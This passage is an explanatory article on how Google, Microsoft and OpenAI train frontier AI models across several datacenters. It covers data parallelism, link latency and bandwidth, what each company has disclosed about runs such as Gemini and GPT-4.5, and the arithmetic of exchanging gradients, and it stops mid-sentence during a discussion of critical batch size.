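# How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI train frontier AI models across several datacenters

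## What it means to train one model in several places

Multi-datacenter training means training a single AI model on chips in more than one place, with a network carrying data between the places during training. For most of the history of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini), developers trained each model in one datacenter, on one *cluster*, a set of chips joined by a fast internal network so that they work, in effect, as a single machine. The largest developers have begun to move beyond a single cluster. Google trained Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 across several datacenters, OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, and Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber.

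*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this *distributed* training because one company coordinates the whole run. It keeps *decentralised* for runs in which many volunteers or small firms pool their computers with nobody in charge. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses "decentralized" in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* for one large run over 23 sites on a private network, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed.

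### One training step

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, a program feeds the model a *batch* of text, has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) and measures how wrong the predictions were. It uses the errors to calculate the *gradient*, a list with one number per parameter, giving the direction and size of the correction. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly.

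Batches are large. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used up to 63 million tokens at a time for its v3 model, by Epoch AI's account, and no single chip could get through that in a reasonable time. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describe how developers divide the work:

1. Each *replica*, a full working copy of the model on its own group of chips, takes a share of the batch.
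2. Each replica calculates a gradient from its share alone.
3. An operation called an *all-reduce* adds up the gradients of all replicas and gives each one the result.
4. Every replica makes the same adjustment, so that all copies are identical again when the next batch arrives.

This is *data parallelism*, which divides the data and leaves each copy of the model whole. The shares can be unequal. Suppose campus A has 100,000 chips and campus B has 75,000, so A processes four sevenths of each batch and B three sevenths. If A's gradient for some parameter is 0.14 and B's is 0.21, the combined gradient is (4 × 0.14 + 3 × 0.21) / 7 = 0.17, and both campuses use that to update the parameter. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its examples, so a single machine processing the whole batch would also get 0.17, apart from rounding. Splitting a run this way therefore doesn't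 harm the model, and its only drawbacks are the added time and communication.

In *synchronous* training, all replicas combine their gradients and update together at every step. None can go ahead until the slowest has finished, so a single chip running 10% slow slows the whole run by 10%. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a bottleneck anywhere holds up the entire job and leaves the other GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI) idle. Google experimented with looser, asynchronous schemes as early as 2012, but developers went back to synchronous training because newer models did not train reliably without it. According to Patel and colleagues, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok were all trained this way.

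### Why one copy of the model stays in one cluster

Data parallelism alone stops working once a model outgrows a chip's memory. Under the usual training method, a chip must hold about 10 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself and two running averages that the training program keeps for it. Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind work out the limit in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. One of Google's TPU v5p chips, with 96 gigabytes of memory, has room for roughly 9 billion parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion, so its parameters and running averages alone would fill more than 40 of these chips.

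Developers therefore also use *model parallelism*, which splits one copy of the model among many chips. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. *Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic within each layer among chips, and *pipeline parallelism* gives different layers to different chips. Large training runs combine these methods. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agora* that Meta trained that Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs by combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism with a fourth method that divides the text along its length.

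How far apart the chips can be depends on the bandwidth and latency of the link between them. *Bandwidth* is how many bits the link carries per second, and adding fiber increases it. The gradient of a 13-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per number, is 26 gigabytes. A business internet line of 10 gigabits per second would take about 21 seconds to carry it one way, and a 400-gigabit link about half a second. *Latency* is how long a signal takes to cross the link. Adding fiber doesn't reduce it, because over long distances it depends mostly on how far the signal travels. Light in glass fiber travels about 208,000 km per second, so a round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States takes 43.2 milliseconds, by Patel and colleagues' figures.

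Tensor parallelism is very sensitive to both. The chips have to swap intermediate results twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass, and the next calculation cannot begin until each swap finishes. One of the textbook's exercises has a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers training on 4,096 TPUs at about 0.3 seconds per step. Four swaps in each of the 40 layers make 160 swaps per step. If half of every layer were 1,000 km away, each swap would spend at least 5 milliseconds in transit, adding at least 0.8 seconds of waiting to every step. Tensor parallelism would also send more data over the long link than data parallelism, because intermediate results grow with the number of tokens in the batch, while gradients stay the same size. With the exercise's batch of 3 million tokens, the textbook's formulas imply about 200 times as many bytes per layer.

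Data parallelism needs only one combined gradient per step. The program computes the gradient layer by layer, starting from the last, so it can send the finished parts while the chips compute the rest. Whether the exchange finishes in time to avoid a delay depends on the distance and the network link, but the problem is at least manageable.

Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. According to Avraham and colleagues, connections within a server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, and connections between servers carry tens. A TPU v5p gets about 6 gigabytes per second for traffic that leaves its *pod*, the group of up to 8,960 chips that Google wires together directly. The usual approach in How To Scale Your Model is to use model parallelism within a pod, or a related scheme that spreads the stored parameters over the pod's chips, and pure data parallelism between pods.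 Google's Gemini Team reported the same arrangement for Gemini Ultra in *Gemini* (2023).

Keeping each copy of a model at one site is more economical, but it isn't strictly necessary. Pipeline parallelism sends data only from one stage to the next, so it demands far less of the network than tensor parallelism. Avraham and colleagues, who work at the startup Pluralis Research, compressed that traffic roughly a hundredfold and trained a model in seven pipeline stages over ordinary internet connections. The run took 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, and reached 63% of the efficiency of a conventional setup. But the model had only 8.6 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3 has nearly fifty times as many, and nothing suggests that Google or Microsoft split single copies of their models between distant sites this way.

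### How much of the machine does useful work

Accounts of large training runs use two easily confused percentages to measure waste. *Model FLOP utilization*, or MFU, is the share of the chips' peak computing speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). In the exercise above, 4,096 TPUs at full speed would finish a step in 0.12 seconds; the figure of 0.3 seconds assumes an MFU of 40%. At ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, MFU once fell from 40% to 30% as one chip after another became slightly slower. The drop was equivalent to losing a quarter of the chips, and it lasted until engineers found the slow ones, removed them and restarted the run.

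*Goodput* is the share of a job's elapsed time that goes into useful new training steps. Crashes, restarts and repeated steps lower it. The Gemini Team reported a rise from 85% to 97% for its largest job, which would mean twelve more days of progress over a 100-day run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a slightly different measure for the newer model, the share of time the chips were computing, which was 93.4%. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks, so goodput by the older definition was probably nearer 89%.

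When a training run spans several sites, a slow link lowers MFU because chips wait within each step, while a link failure that halts the run lowers goodput. A company could accurately report a high figure for one while the other was low.

### How far apart "several places" can be

Patel and colleagues sort the distances into three levels. The delays below are based on Epoch AI's figure of 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, except the coast-to-coast delay, which is half the round-trip time given earlier. Switches and indirect cable routes would add to all of these delays.

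| Arrangement | Distance | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | under 1 km | under 0.005 milliseconds |
| Campuses in one region | under 100 km | under 0.5 milliseconds |
| Regions across a country | hundreds to thousands of km | 5 milliseconds at 1,000 km, about 22 from coast to coast |

Google's sites around Omaha are one example of a region. Three of them, in Nebraska and Iowa, are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth is about 50 miles away in Lincoln.

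Even the delay in the top row matters to engineers, because delays inside a cluster are only a few microseconds and one kilometer of fiber can double them. According to *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft built its Atlanta datacenter with two stories partly to keep the cables between racks short.

A datacenter is one building or facility, so two on the same property already count as "multiple datacenters". The Gemini Team used that phrase for both Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 without giving distances. Kryś and colleagues note that the distances for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 are not public either, and Epoch AI thinks Gemini 2.5 was trained in nearby buildings. The delay between opposite coasts is several thousand times the delay between neighboring buildings, so readers can infer little about the delay from the phrase alone.

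### Power and land

Distance only makes training harder, but companies accept it because power and land at one site run out before their demand for chips does. Microsoft wrote in *Infinite scale* that large training jobs are "quickly outpacing the power and space constraints of a single facility", and it attributes the distance between its first and second Fairwater sites to the availability of land and power. Microsoft is promoting a product, but outside analysts give the same explanation. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 used well above 100 megawatts, the consumption of about 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

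That much electricity is hard to find in one place in the United States, according to Epoch AI. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". Requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. The strongest transmission corridors carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Smaller amounts of power are much easier to find. Epoch AI listed 23 gas plants in the eastern half of the country that each had 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, over 10 gigawatts in total.

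Companies still have reasons to prefer a single campus. It has fewer links that can fail, uses simpler software, and needs permits from fewer authorities. It would also be better suited to a future training method that needed more communication. Epoch AI expects developers to get as much power as they can at each site and to split a run only when they have no other option. Even then, it envisions each site using a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

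### The question for governments

Several groups have proposed international agreements to restrict the training of the most powerful AI systems, and most of the proposals rely on controlling the chips. This is easier when training happens at large single sites, which are easy to detect and owned by few organizations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains what changes if training runs can be split across sites. Suppose a forbidden run needs 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If they must all be in one place, inspectors need to watch only the few datacenters that can hold that many. If 20 datacenters with 5,000 chips each can do the same job, inspectors have to find and watch those too. Scher and Thiergart think that a split that raised the cost by 30% would not deter a government determined to cheat.

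A site with 5,000 chips might also be hard to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

Scher and Thiergart expected that distributed training would become practical for a government of this sort, though they said they based this on a "cursory understanding of the literature". Part of their evidence was that Google had trained Gemini across several datacenters, which they took as a sign that training doesn't fundamentally require a few large sites. Whether it is also a sign that a state could spread a forbidden run over twenty or more small hidden sites depends on how far apart Google's datacenters were, what connected them, and above all how big each one was.

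## What the three companies have done, announced and left unsaid

Google has answered those questions only in part, and OpenAI has answered fewer of them. Microsoft has been open about the distance and the cables but has not named a model trained this way. The public record consists of a few paragraphs in technical reports, some remarks by executives, a good deal of marketing, and outsiders' estimates based on satellite images and regulatory filings. The source of a claim matters. A company's explanation of how it trained a model already in use describes a method that has worked at least once, but a company may announce that its network can join a million chips without ever having tried it.

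### Gemini Ultra

Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the first Gemini generation, in December 2023. *Gemini* describes the hardware in about a page. The Gemini Team trained the model on TPU v4 chips, which Google installs in superpods of 4,096. An optical switch attached to each superpod can rearrange its chips, in blocks of 64, within about ten seconds, and the team kept a few blocks per superpod for standby and maintenance. Google's own network connected the superpods, which were in "multiple datacenters". A single program controlled them all as they trained one model synchronously, so engineers did not have to train separate models and merge them afterwards.

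The people who did the work reported all this, and nobody seems to dispute it. But they did not say how many datacenters or superpods they used, how far apart the datacenters were, or how fast the links were. All they said about the network was that its latency and bandwidth were sufficient for synchronous training.

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, gave slightly more detail a week after the launch. He told the trade publication DCD that Google had used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", and that it doesn't disclose how many locations there were. If he meant superpods by "clusters", Google used at least two sites with two superpods each, or 16,384 chips, and possibly many more. Google had trained its previous flagship model, PaLM 2, at a single facility, according to DCD.

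"Sites" more naturally means separate properties than neighboring buildings, and one of Kurian's two reasons for spreading the run supports that reading. He said that it protected the run if one site had trouble with its power. Buildings on one campus may depend on the same substation, so separate properties give better protection. His other reason, that it let Google use more machines than the space and power of one place would allow, fits either reading, because the "one place" could be a single building.

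This second reason may hold even though adding sites to a synchronous run should add ways for it to stop. Google kept several copies of the model's current state in the chips' memory, so that the run could recover from an intact copy after a failure. If some of those copies were at another site, a power cut at the first would interrupt the run without destroying its latest progress.

### Gemini 2.5 and the meaning of "multiple datacenters"

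Google described Gemini 2.5 in almost the same words in 2025. The Gemini Team wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that they had used several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, "distributed across multiple datacenters", with synchronous data parallelism between the pods. Each pod is presumably in one building because its chips are wired directly together, so there would have been at least two buildings with at least 8,960 chips each. The team again gave no distances between the datacenters.

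Epoch AI has tried to fill the gap with an estimate. Judging by when Google announced the model, it assumed that the training took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A TPU v5p chip can perform 918 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. One pod, running at 30% of that speed for 100 days, gets through

8,960 × 918 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

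so the run needed somewhere between 2 and 20 pods, in round numbers. Epoch AI then "suspects" that these pods stood in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all of them on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. This is in a note. In the body of the article the nearby buildings appear as plain fact, and a reader who skips the notes won't find out that they are a guess.

The calculation gives the number of pods but not their location. A run of this size, which Epoch AI puts at 20 to 200 megawatts, would fit on one large campus, and Epoch AI also argues that companies split a run only when they have to. This is some evidence that the pods were all on one campus. But Google spread Gemini Ultra, an earlier and presumably smaller run, over several sites. A campus that is big enough in total may not have enough free chips of the right kind. At Council Bluffs in Iowa, for example, ordinary computing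 takes up a significant part of the capacity, as Patel and colleagues point out.

Kurian's remark doesn't settle the question either, because he was speaking about the earlier model, which was trained on older chips. A TPU v5p pod has more than twice as many chips as a TPU v4 superpod, and each chip is faster, so Google could have fitted a bigger training run into fewer datacenters.

Better evidence comes from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2025 interview that Google was already training in several datacenters. He believed that the technical report for Gemini 1.5 had mentioned several metro areas, with part of the computing in each and a "pretty long latency but high bandwidth connection" between them. Later in the interview he said that Google's networks let it use "many, many pods in multiple metro areas for our largest training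 runs", and that it could do this fully synchronously.

That seems inconsistent with neighboring buildings, because a signal crosses a campus in less than 0.005 milliseconds, which is too short to call a long latency. Dean also said the distance did little harm because a step of a large run usually takes a few seconds, so it hardly matters if the other datacenter is 50 milliseconds away. Fifty milliseconds is more than the round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States. He may have picked the number only to illustrate the point, but it would be a strange choice if the datacenters all stood side by side. Dean may have been referring to Gemini 2.5. Its training data run up to January 2025, so Google was probably training the model, or had just finished, when he talked about its largest runs.

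This evidence has weaknesses. Dean was citing the Gemini 1.5 report from memory, and he didn't mention Gemini 2.5. "Metro area" is also nearly as vague as "datacenter". Omaha and Lincoln, for example, are separate metro areas, yet a signal takes only about 0.4 milliseconds to travel between Google's sites there. Google's other large group of campuses is around Columbus, Ohio, nearly 700 miles from Omaha. In September 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that a Google program called MegaScaler could divide a synchronous run among pods on one campus and among campuses in one region. They wrote that Google could still add a connection between the Ohio group and the Iowa and Nebraska group. If that was right, and nothing changed in the following months, Dean's metro areas were probably tens of miles apart.

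Google's largest runs of this period more likely spanned separate campuses than neighboring buildings, and Gemini 2.5 was probably one of those runs. Still, the Gemini Team's wording is compatible with Epoch AI's version. Gemini 2.5 is a precedent for training a leading model synchronously between cities only if Dean's description applies to it. If Epoch AI is right, the model shows only that Google can connect buildings on one campus.

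### A million chips in one "cluster"

In April 2026, Google introduced a new training chip, the TPU 8t, and a network for it called Virgo. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) wrote in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google could connect 134,000 of these chips in a single datacenter, and more than a million across several sites as one training cluster.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a TPU 8t superpod of 9,600 chips, so 134,000 chips are about 14 superpods. Virgo joins these with up to 47 petabits per second of bisection bandwidth, the amount of traffic that can flow between two equal halves of the network. Google relies on Pathways and JAX, the same software that coordinated Gemini Ultra, to go beyond a single datacenter.

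The datacenters Google has in mind would be among the largest computing sites in the world. Reaching a million chips would take eight of them, seven with the full 134,000 and one about half full. For customers who prefer Nvidia's chips, Vahdat and Lohmeyer gave similar figures of 80,000 in one datacenter and up to 960,000 across several sites, which would fill twelve datacenters. Neither post discusses joining many small sites.

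The posts don't report a finished training run on this system. Gupta and Mugazambi wrote that a full datacenter delivers over 1,700 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) with "near-linear scaling". But 134,000 chips with a peak speed of 12.6 petaflops each would total about 1,690 exaflops, so the figure looks like a specification calculated from the speed of one chip rather than a measurement of the chips working together. Google's cloud customers could not yet use the chips, which were due "soon", though Google may have been training on them internally by then. Vahdat and Lohmeyer wrote that Google's flagship Gemini models run on the broader system that includes the chips, but they didn't link any particular model to a cluster of several sites.

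In 2023 DCD expected to learn soon how far apart the facilities could be, because Google was about to offer its cloud customers the technique it had used to distribute Gemini Ultra, and the limits on latency would indicate the distance. More than two years later, neither post gave a bandwidth, a latency or a maximum distance for the connections between datacenters, and the 47 petabits per second applied only to the network inside one datacenter. Vahdat and Lohmeyer did write of turning "globally distributed infrastructure" into one supercomputer, but it is probably safer to read that as advertising. Taken literally, it would mean training across oceans, which Patel and colleagues expected to be significantly harder than training across land.

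Google also uses the word "cluster" confusingly. It called a million chips at eight sites a single cluster, but in the usual sense they would be at least eight. The usual sense is the one that matters for GPT-4.5.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and some of the people who built it later discussed the work in a recorded conversation called *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who publishes his notes online, transcribed parts of it. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and that no single cluster had enough computing power for it. "We had to go to multicluster training," he said while explaining why OpenAI couldn't have trained the model on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4. He also said that the run was at the edge of what the team could keep up with.

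GPT-4.5 is therefore a completed run across more than one cluster, according to someone who was responsible for it. Tootoonchian's account is weaker evidence about distance than anything from Google, which at least used the word "datacenters". In the passages that Lockwood transcribed, he didn't give the number of clusters, their locations or the type of chip, or say whether the clusters combined their gradients at every step.

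Several clusters can share a campus. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's largest machines in these years and, according to SemiAnalysis, built up the Arizona site one building at a time. It finished one building with Nvidia H100s in 2023, one with the newer H200s in 2024 and two with GB200s in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that the four buildings together hold about 130,000 GPUs. If each building has its own internal network, a run over two of them would be multicluster training, although the cable between them might be only a few hundred meters long. Microsoft also had an older cluster in Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. A run that joined Iowa to Arizona, over a thousand miles away, would fit Tootoonchian's description equally well. SemiAnalysis doesn't connect GPT-4.5 with either site.

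*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper that Lockwood quotes and attributes to OpenAI, is about the strain that large training runs put on the electricity supply. The chips in a synchronous job all work and pause together, so their power use rises and falls together too. The paper describes the machines in such a job as filling most of a datacenter, "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". This suggests that OpenAI regards runs over several datacenters as normal. But the description is general and not tied to a particular model, and "the same grid" could mean one local utility or the interconnected system that covers most of the eastern United States, including both Wisconsin and Georgia.

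None of this confirms that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on separate campuses. Listing the model as an example of training between distant sites goes beyond what Tootoonchian claimed, at least in these passages.

### Microsoft's linked sites

Microsoft, by contrast, has disclosed where its sites are and how it connected them, but it has not named a model trained across them.

The plan became known through an outside analysis in September 2024, in which Patel and colleagues reported that Microsoft and OpenAI intended to join several very large campuses and carry out giant training runs across the country. They expected the two companies to be the first with a computing system of several gigawatts. Microsoft's Russinovich told the news site Semafor, in an interview Lockwood also quotes, that the only feasible way to train some models might be across datacenters, "or even across regions".

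At Microsoft's 2025 developer conference, Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud and AI division, presented the AI WAN, a dedicated network between the company's AI datacenters. He said it had a bandwidth of up to 400 terabits per second and that customers could use it to train models across several regions of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had therefore publicly confirmed the general plan before it opened the first Fairwater site, though not the details of OpenAI's part in it.

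That site, in Atlanta, went into operation in October 2025. In November, Microsoft announced in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it had linked the new datacenter to the other Fairwater site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to form an "AI superfactory". The two are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Light would take about 5.6 milliseconds to travel that far through a straight fiber.

Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes a network with three layers. Very fast connections within each rack handle model parallelism, an Ethernet network across the building carries data-parallel traffic between racks, and the AI WAN connects one site to another. When Guthrie showed visitors around in November, he mentioned another layer between the building network and the AI WAN. A second Fairwater datacenter under construction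 near the first would connect to it over a local network at one petabit per second, two and a half times the figure he had given for the AI WAN.

Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft general manager, made the strongest claim in the announcement. He said that the superfactory was running one complex job on millions of pieces of hardware, and that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job." He used the present tense, as if this were already happening between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

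It can't have been, because Wisconsin had no working supercomputer at the time of the launch, though the fiber may well have reached the site. In the November tour recorded in Dwarkesh Patel's *Satya Nadella*, Guthrie spoke of the Fairwaters near Milwaukee as "being built". Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, which tracks the site with satellite images and company statements, reports that the first building looked complete in January 2026 but was still not fully operational, and that it started work on April 16. Microsoft (2026) confirmed in June that it had brought the equipment online in April and that the facility was by then fully operational.

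Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more careful than Speirs. Patel asked him whether all this bandwidth was a bet on a future model so large that it would need two whole regions. Nadella said "the goal" was to combine the computing power of several sites for a large training job, and that Microsoft would also use the sites to generate data and to serve finished models to users. He then explained that the design was meant to let one run a training job in Atlanta and extend it to Wisconsin.

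Speirs might still have been right in a looser sense. Microsoft wrote in *Infinite scale* that it had also connected Atlanta to its older AI supercomputers, so in theory a job could have spanned Atlanta and one of those. It also said that training is no longer one monolithic job. Developers train a model on a large body of text, then refine it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. They also use models to produce artificial training data. If Atlanta updates the model while another site runs copies of it that attempt tasks or write training data, a network of sites is supporting one job. But those sites don't have to combine gradients at every step, so the connection between them can be far slower. Microsoft says it built the AI WAN to distribute all these kinds of work, and it doesn't specify which kind Speirs had in mind.

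Russinovich also said in the same announcement that developers would need to train across regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", since nobody else had reached Microsoft's scale. This seems to contradict Dean, who nine months earlier had talked about synchronous runs across several metro areas. Both could be right if Google's metro areas were within about 50 miles of each other and Russinovich was thinking of regions hundreds of miles apart. Russinovich may also not have known what Google does.

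Microsoft may also have had little need to use the link at first. Guthrie said that the Atlanta building alone had about ten times the capacity used to train GPT-5. A developer could therefore train the next generation of models in that one building. As long as one building is enough, splitting a run across two sites adds difficulty for little gain.

The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites, at either end of the link, have both been working since April 2026. Microsoft's June announcement covered construction, jobs and local suppliers, but didn't mention Atlanta or a joint training run. News coverage during 2026 does not appear to name any model trained across the two sites. Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users of the Wisconsin site.

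The available information on one of Microsoft's own models, MAI-Base-1, suggests that the company trained it at a single location. Lockwood records that Microsoft used 8,192 GB200 GPUs in one InfiniBand network, probably in Arizona. InfiniBand is Nvidia's networking technology for clusters. The Fairwater datacenters use Ethernet, so this was almost certainly a different cluster.

The lack of a named model is only weak evidence that no such run has taken place. OpenAI could have completed a 100-day run since April without saying where. Patel and colleagues observed in 2024 that the leading companies had almost stopped publishing how they keep large runs going, because they regard the methods as a competitive advantage. Microsoft has built two very large sites 700 miles apart and a network meant for training across them, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has trained a frontier model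 that way.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Status | Sites | Distance | Chips | Network | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | Completed run | "Multiple sites", with several clusters at each, according to Kurian | Not given | TPU v4, in superpods of 4,096 | Google's own network between clusters | Number of sites and superpods, locations, bandwidth |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Completed run | "Multiple datacenters"; outside guess of 2 to 4 buildings | Disputed: neighboring buildings or separate metro areas | TPU v5p, in several pods of 8,960 | Not described for this model | Number of pods and sites, locations, bandwidth |
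| TPU 8t clusters (April 2026) | Announced capacity | Several; at least 8 if none exceeds 134,000 chips | Not given | Over 1 million TPU 8t, in superpods of 9,600 | Virgo inside each datacenter; no details of the links between them | Whether Google has completed a run on this scale, and over what distance |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Completed run | More than one cluster, possibly on one campus | Not given | Not given | Not given | Number and location of clusters, how often they exchanged gradients |
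| Fairwater Wisconsin and Atlanta (2025–26) | Link announced November 2025; both ends operating since April 2026 | 2, with more under construction | About 700 miles | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, designed for hundreds of thousands per site | AI WAN over dedicated fiber, up to 400 terabits per second | Any model trained across both sites |

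## Exchanging gradients between distant sites

Whether Microsoft's 400 terabits per second is a lot depends on how much data a training run has to send between sites, and how often. If developers divide the work as Google did for Gemini, with model parallelism inside each superpod or site and data parallelism between sites, they only have to send gradients over the long distance.

### The exchange in three steps

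Suppose two sites hold eight replicas each. If every replica sent its own gradient to the other site, eight gradients would cross the link in each direction at every step. One would be enough, because the other site needs only the total. In *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* (2025), NVIDIA describes a method that sends only the total, the *hierarchical all-reduce*:

1. Within each site, the chips add up the gradients of the local replicas. Each chip ends up with the total for a different slice of the parameters.
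2. Between the sites, each chip swaps its slice with the chip that holds the same slice at the other end, and both add the two together.
3. Within each site, the chips pass the finished slices around until every replica has the whole gradient.

If the gradients for a parameter add up to 1.2 at site A and 2.0 at site B, each site sends one number, its sum, and both calculate the average of all 16 gradients as 3.2 / 16 = 0.20.

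The hierarchical method also crosses the long link fewer times, only once or twice. A common way to run an all-reduce is to arrange the replicas in a ring, where each passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbor. With sixteen replicas, this takes 30 rounds, and if the ring runs through both sites, each round takes at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them.

The hierarchical method takes more memory. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard and Meta, compared it on 64 GPUs with a standard method that spreads each copy's parameters over all the chips in both groups. With plenty of bandwidth between the groups, the hierarchical method was slightly slower, because its extra memory use forced each chip to work on smaller portions of the batch. When the researchers cut that bandwidth to a sixteenth of what the chips could have used, the hierarchical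 method was about 7% faster.

With more than two sites, the sites can form a ring for the second step. Epoch AI calculates that if data travel around the ring in both directions at once, each link carries slightly less than one full gradient each way, regardless of the number of sites. Extra sites therefore add delay but hardly any traffic per link.

### How long the exchange takes

The time for one exchange has two main parts, the signal's travel time and the time it takes to push all the data into the link:

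exchange time ≈ distance × 5 microseconds per km + gradient bits / bandwidth

Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire. If two sites at that distance trained a model with one trillion parameters and exchanged gradients at 16 bits per parameter, each would have to send 16 terabits per step. Both can send at the same time, so the travel time between them counts only once.

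| Bandwidth | Time to send 16 terabits | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 terabits per second | 0.04 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| 5 gigabits per second | about 53 minutes | 0.006 seconds |

Bandwidth affects the time the exchange takes far more than distance does. Moving the two sites to opposite coasts of the United States would add about 16 milliseconds, while replacing the 400-terabit link with a 1-terabit link would add 16 seconds.

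The first row is probably optimistic, because Guthrie's figure for the AI WAN could be the capacity of the whole network rather than of the connection between two sites. The last row is close to what some companies already have between their datacenters. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. However, that model had only 12 billion parameters, and the sites exchanged data far less often than once per training step.

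Patel and colleagues argued the opposite in 2024. They expected latency to become the main limit in the long run, because most of the cost of a cable is in permits and digging, so a company can cheaply add fiber to an existing trench but can't make light travel faster. This is a good argument about cost, but by their own numbers that limit is far off. In their example, a model of about 100 trillion parameters has 400 terabytes to exchange, and bandwidth between regions is 1 petabit (1,000 terabits) per second. The transfer would take 3.2 seconds, about 75 times as long as a signal's round trip between the coasts. Latency would become the main limit only if bandwidth grew much faster than models.

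### Hiding the exchange behind computation

The network can send finished parts of the gradient while the chips compute the rest, so a step ideally takes only as long as the slower of the two activities. The first layer's gradient is the exception because the chips finish it last, leaving no computation to overlap with its transfer. Google's software for *Gemini* planned the exchanges in advance to overlap with computation as much as possible, and NVIDIA's software splits the gradient into chunks for the same purpose.

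How much bandwidth this takes depends mostly on the batch size and the speed of the chips. Calculating the gradient takes about four arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in the batch. Let P be the number of parameters, B the number of tokens in the batch, F the operations per second that all the chips together achieve, and W the bandwidth in bits per second. Ignoring travel time, the exchange between two sites stays hidden if

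16P / W ≤ 4PB / F, or B ≥ 4F / W.

The parameter count P cancels out because the gradient's size and the time needed to compute it both grow in proportion to P. This holds for *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Suppose the two sites have 100,000 H100s in total, each running at 40% of its peak of roughly a quadrillion operations per second. F is then 4 × 10¹⁹. With a batch of 60 million tokens, each step of the trillion-parameter model takes about 9 seconds, including 6 seconds to compute the gradient. (A million such steps, or 60 trillion tokens, would take 104 days, so this is a plausible run.) Sending 16 terabits in those 6 seconds requires 2.7 terabits per second. At 400 terabits per second, the exchange would add almost no time. At 1 terabit per second, each step would take about 19 seconds instead of 9, and at 5 gigabits per second, the chips would wait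 for most of an hour after each 9 seconds of work.

How To Scale Your Model does a similar calculation for Google's chips and gets a minimum batch of only about 71,000 tokens per pod. The textbook concludes that training across pods is "fairly straightforward", but it assumes that every chip can send data out of the pod at full speed. For a pod of 8,960 chips, that adds up to about 450 terabits per second, more than Guthrie's figure for the AI WAN. If the link to another site had a hundredth of that bandwidth, the minimum would rise to 7.1 million tokens per pod. The assumption may be reasonable inside a datacenter, but meeting it between cities would take an extraordinary amount of fiber.

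### The critical batch size

According to the formula, a developer can compensate for a slow link by using a larger batch, because each step then takes longer and the exchange can overlap with more computation. Beyond a certain size, though, larger batches waste computing power.

The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best correction. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate better, and the model reaches the same quality in half as many steps, with the same total number of tokens. In a very large batch the noise is nearly gone already, so more tokens add little. The *critical batch size* marks the transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, write the relation as

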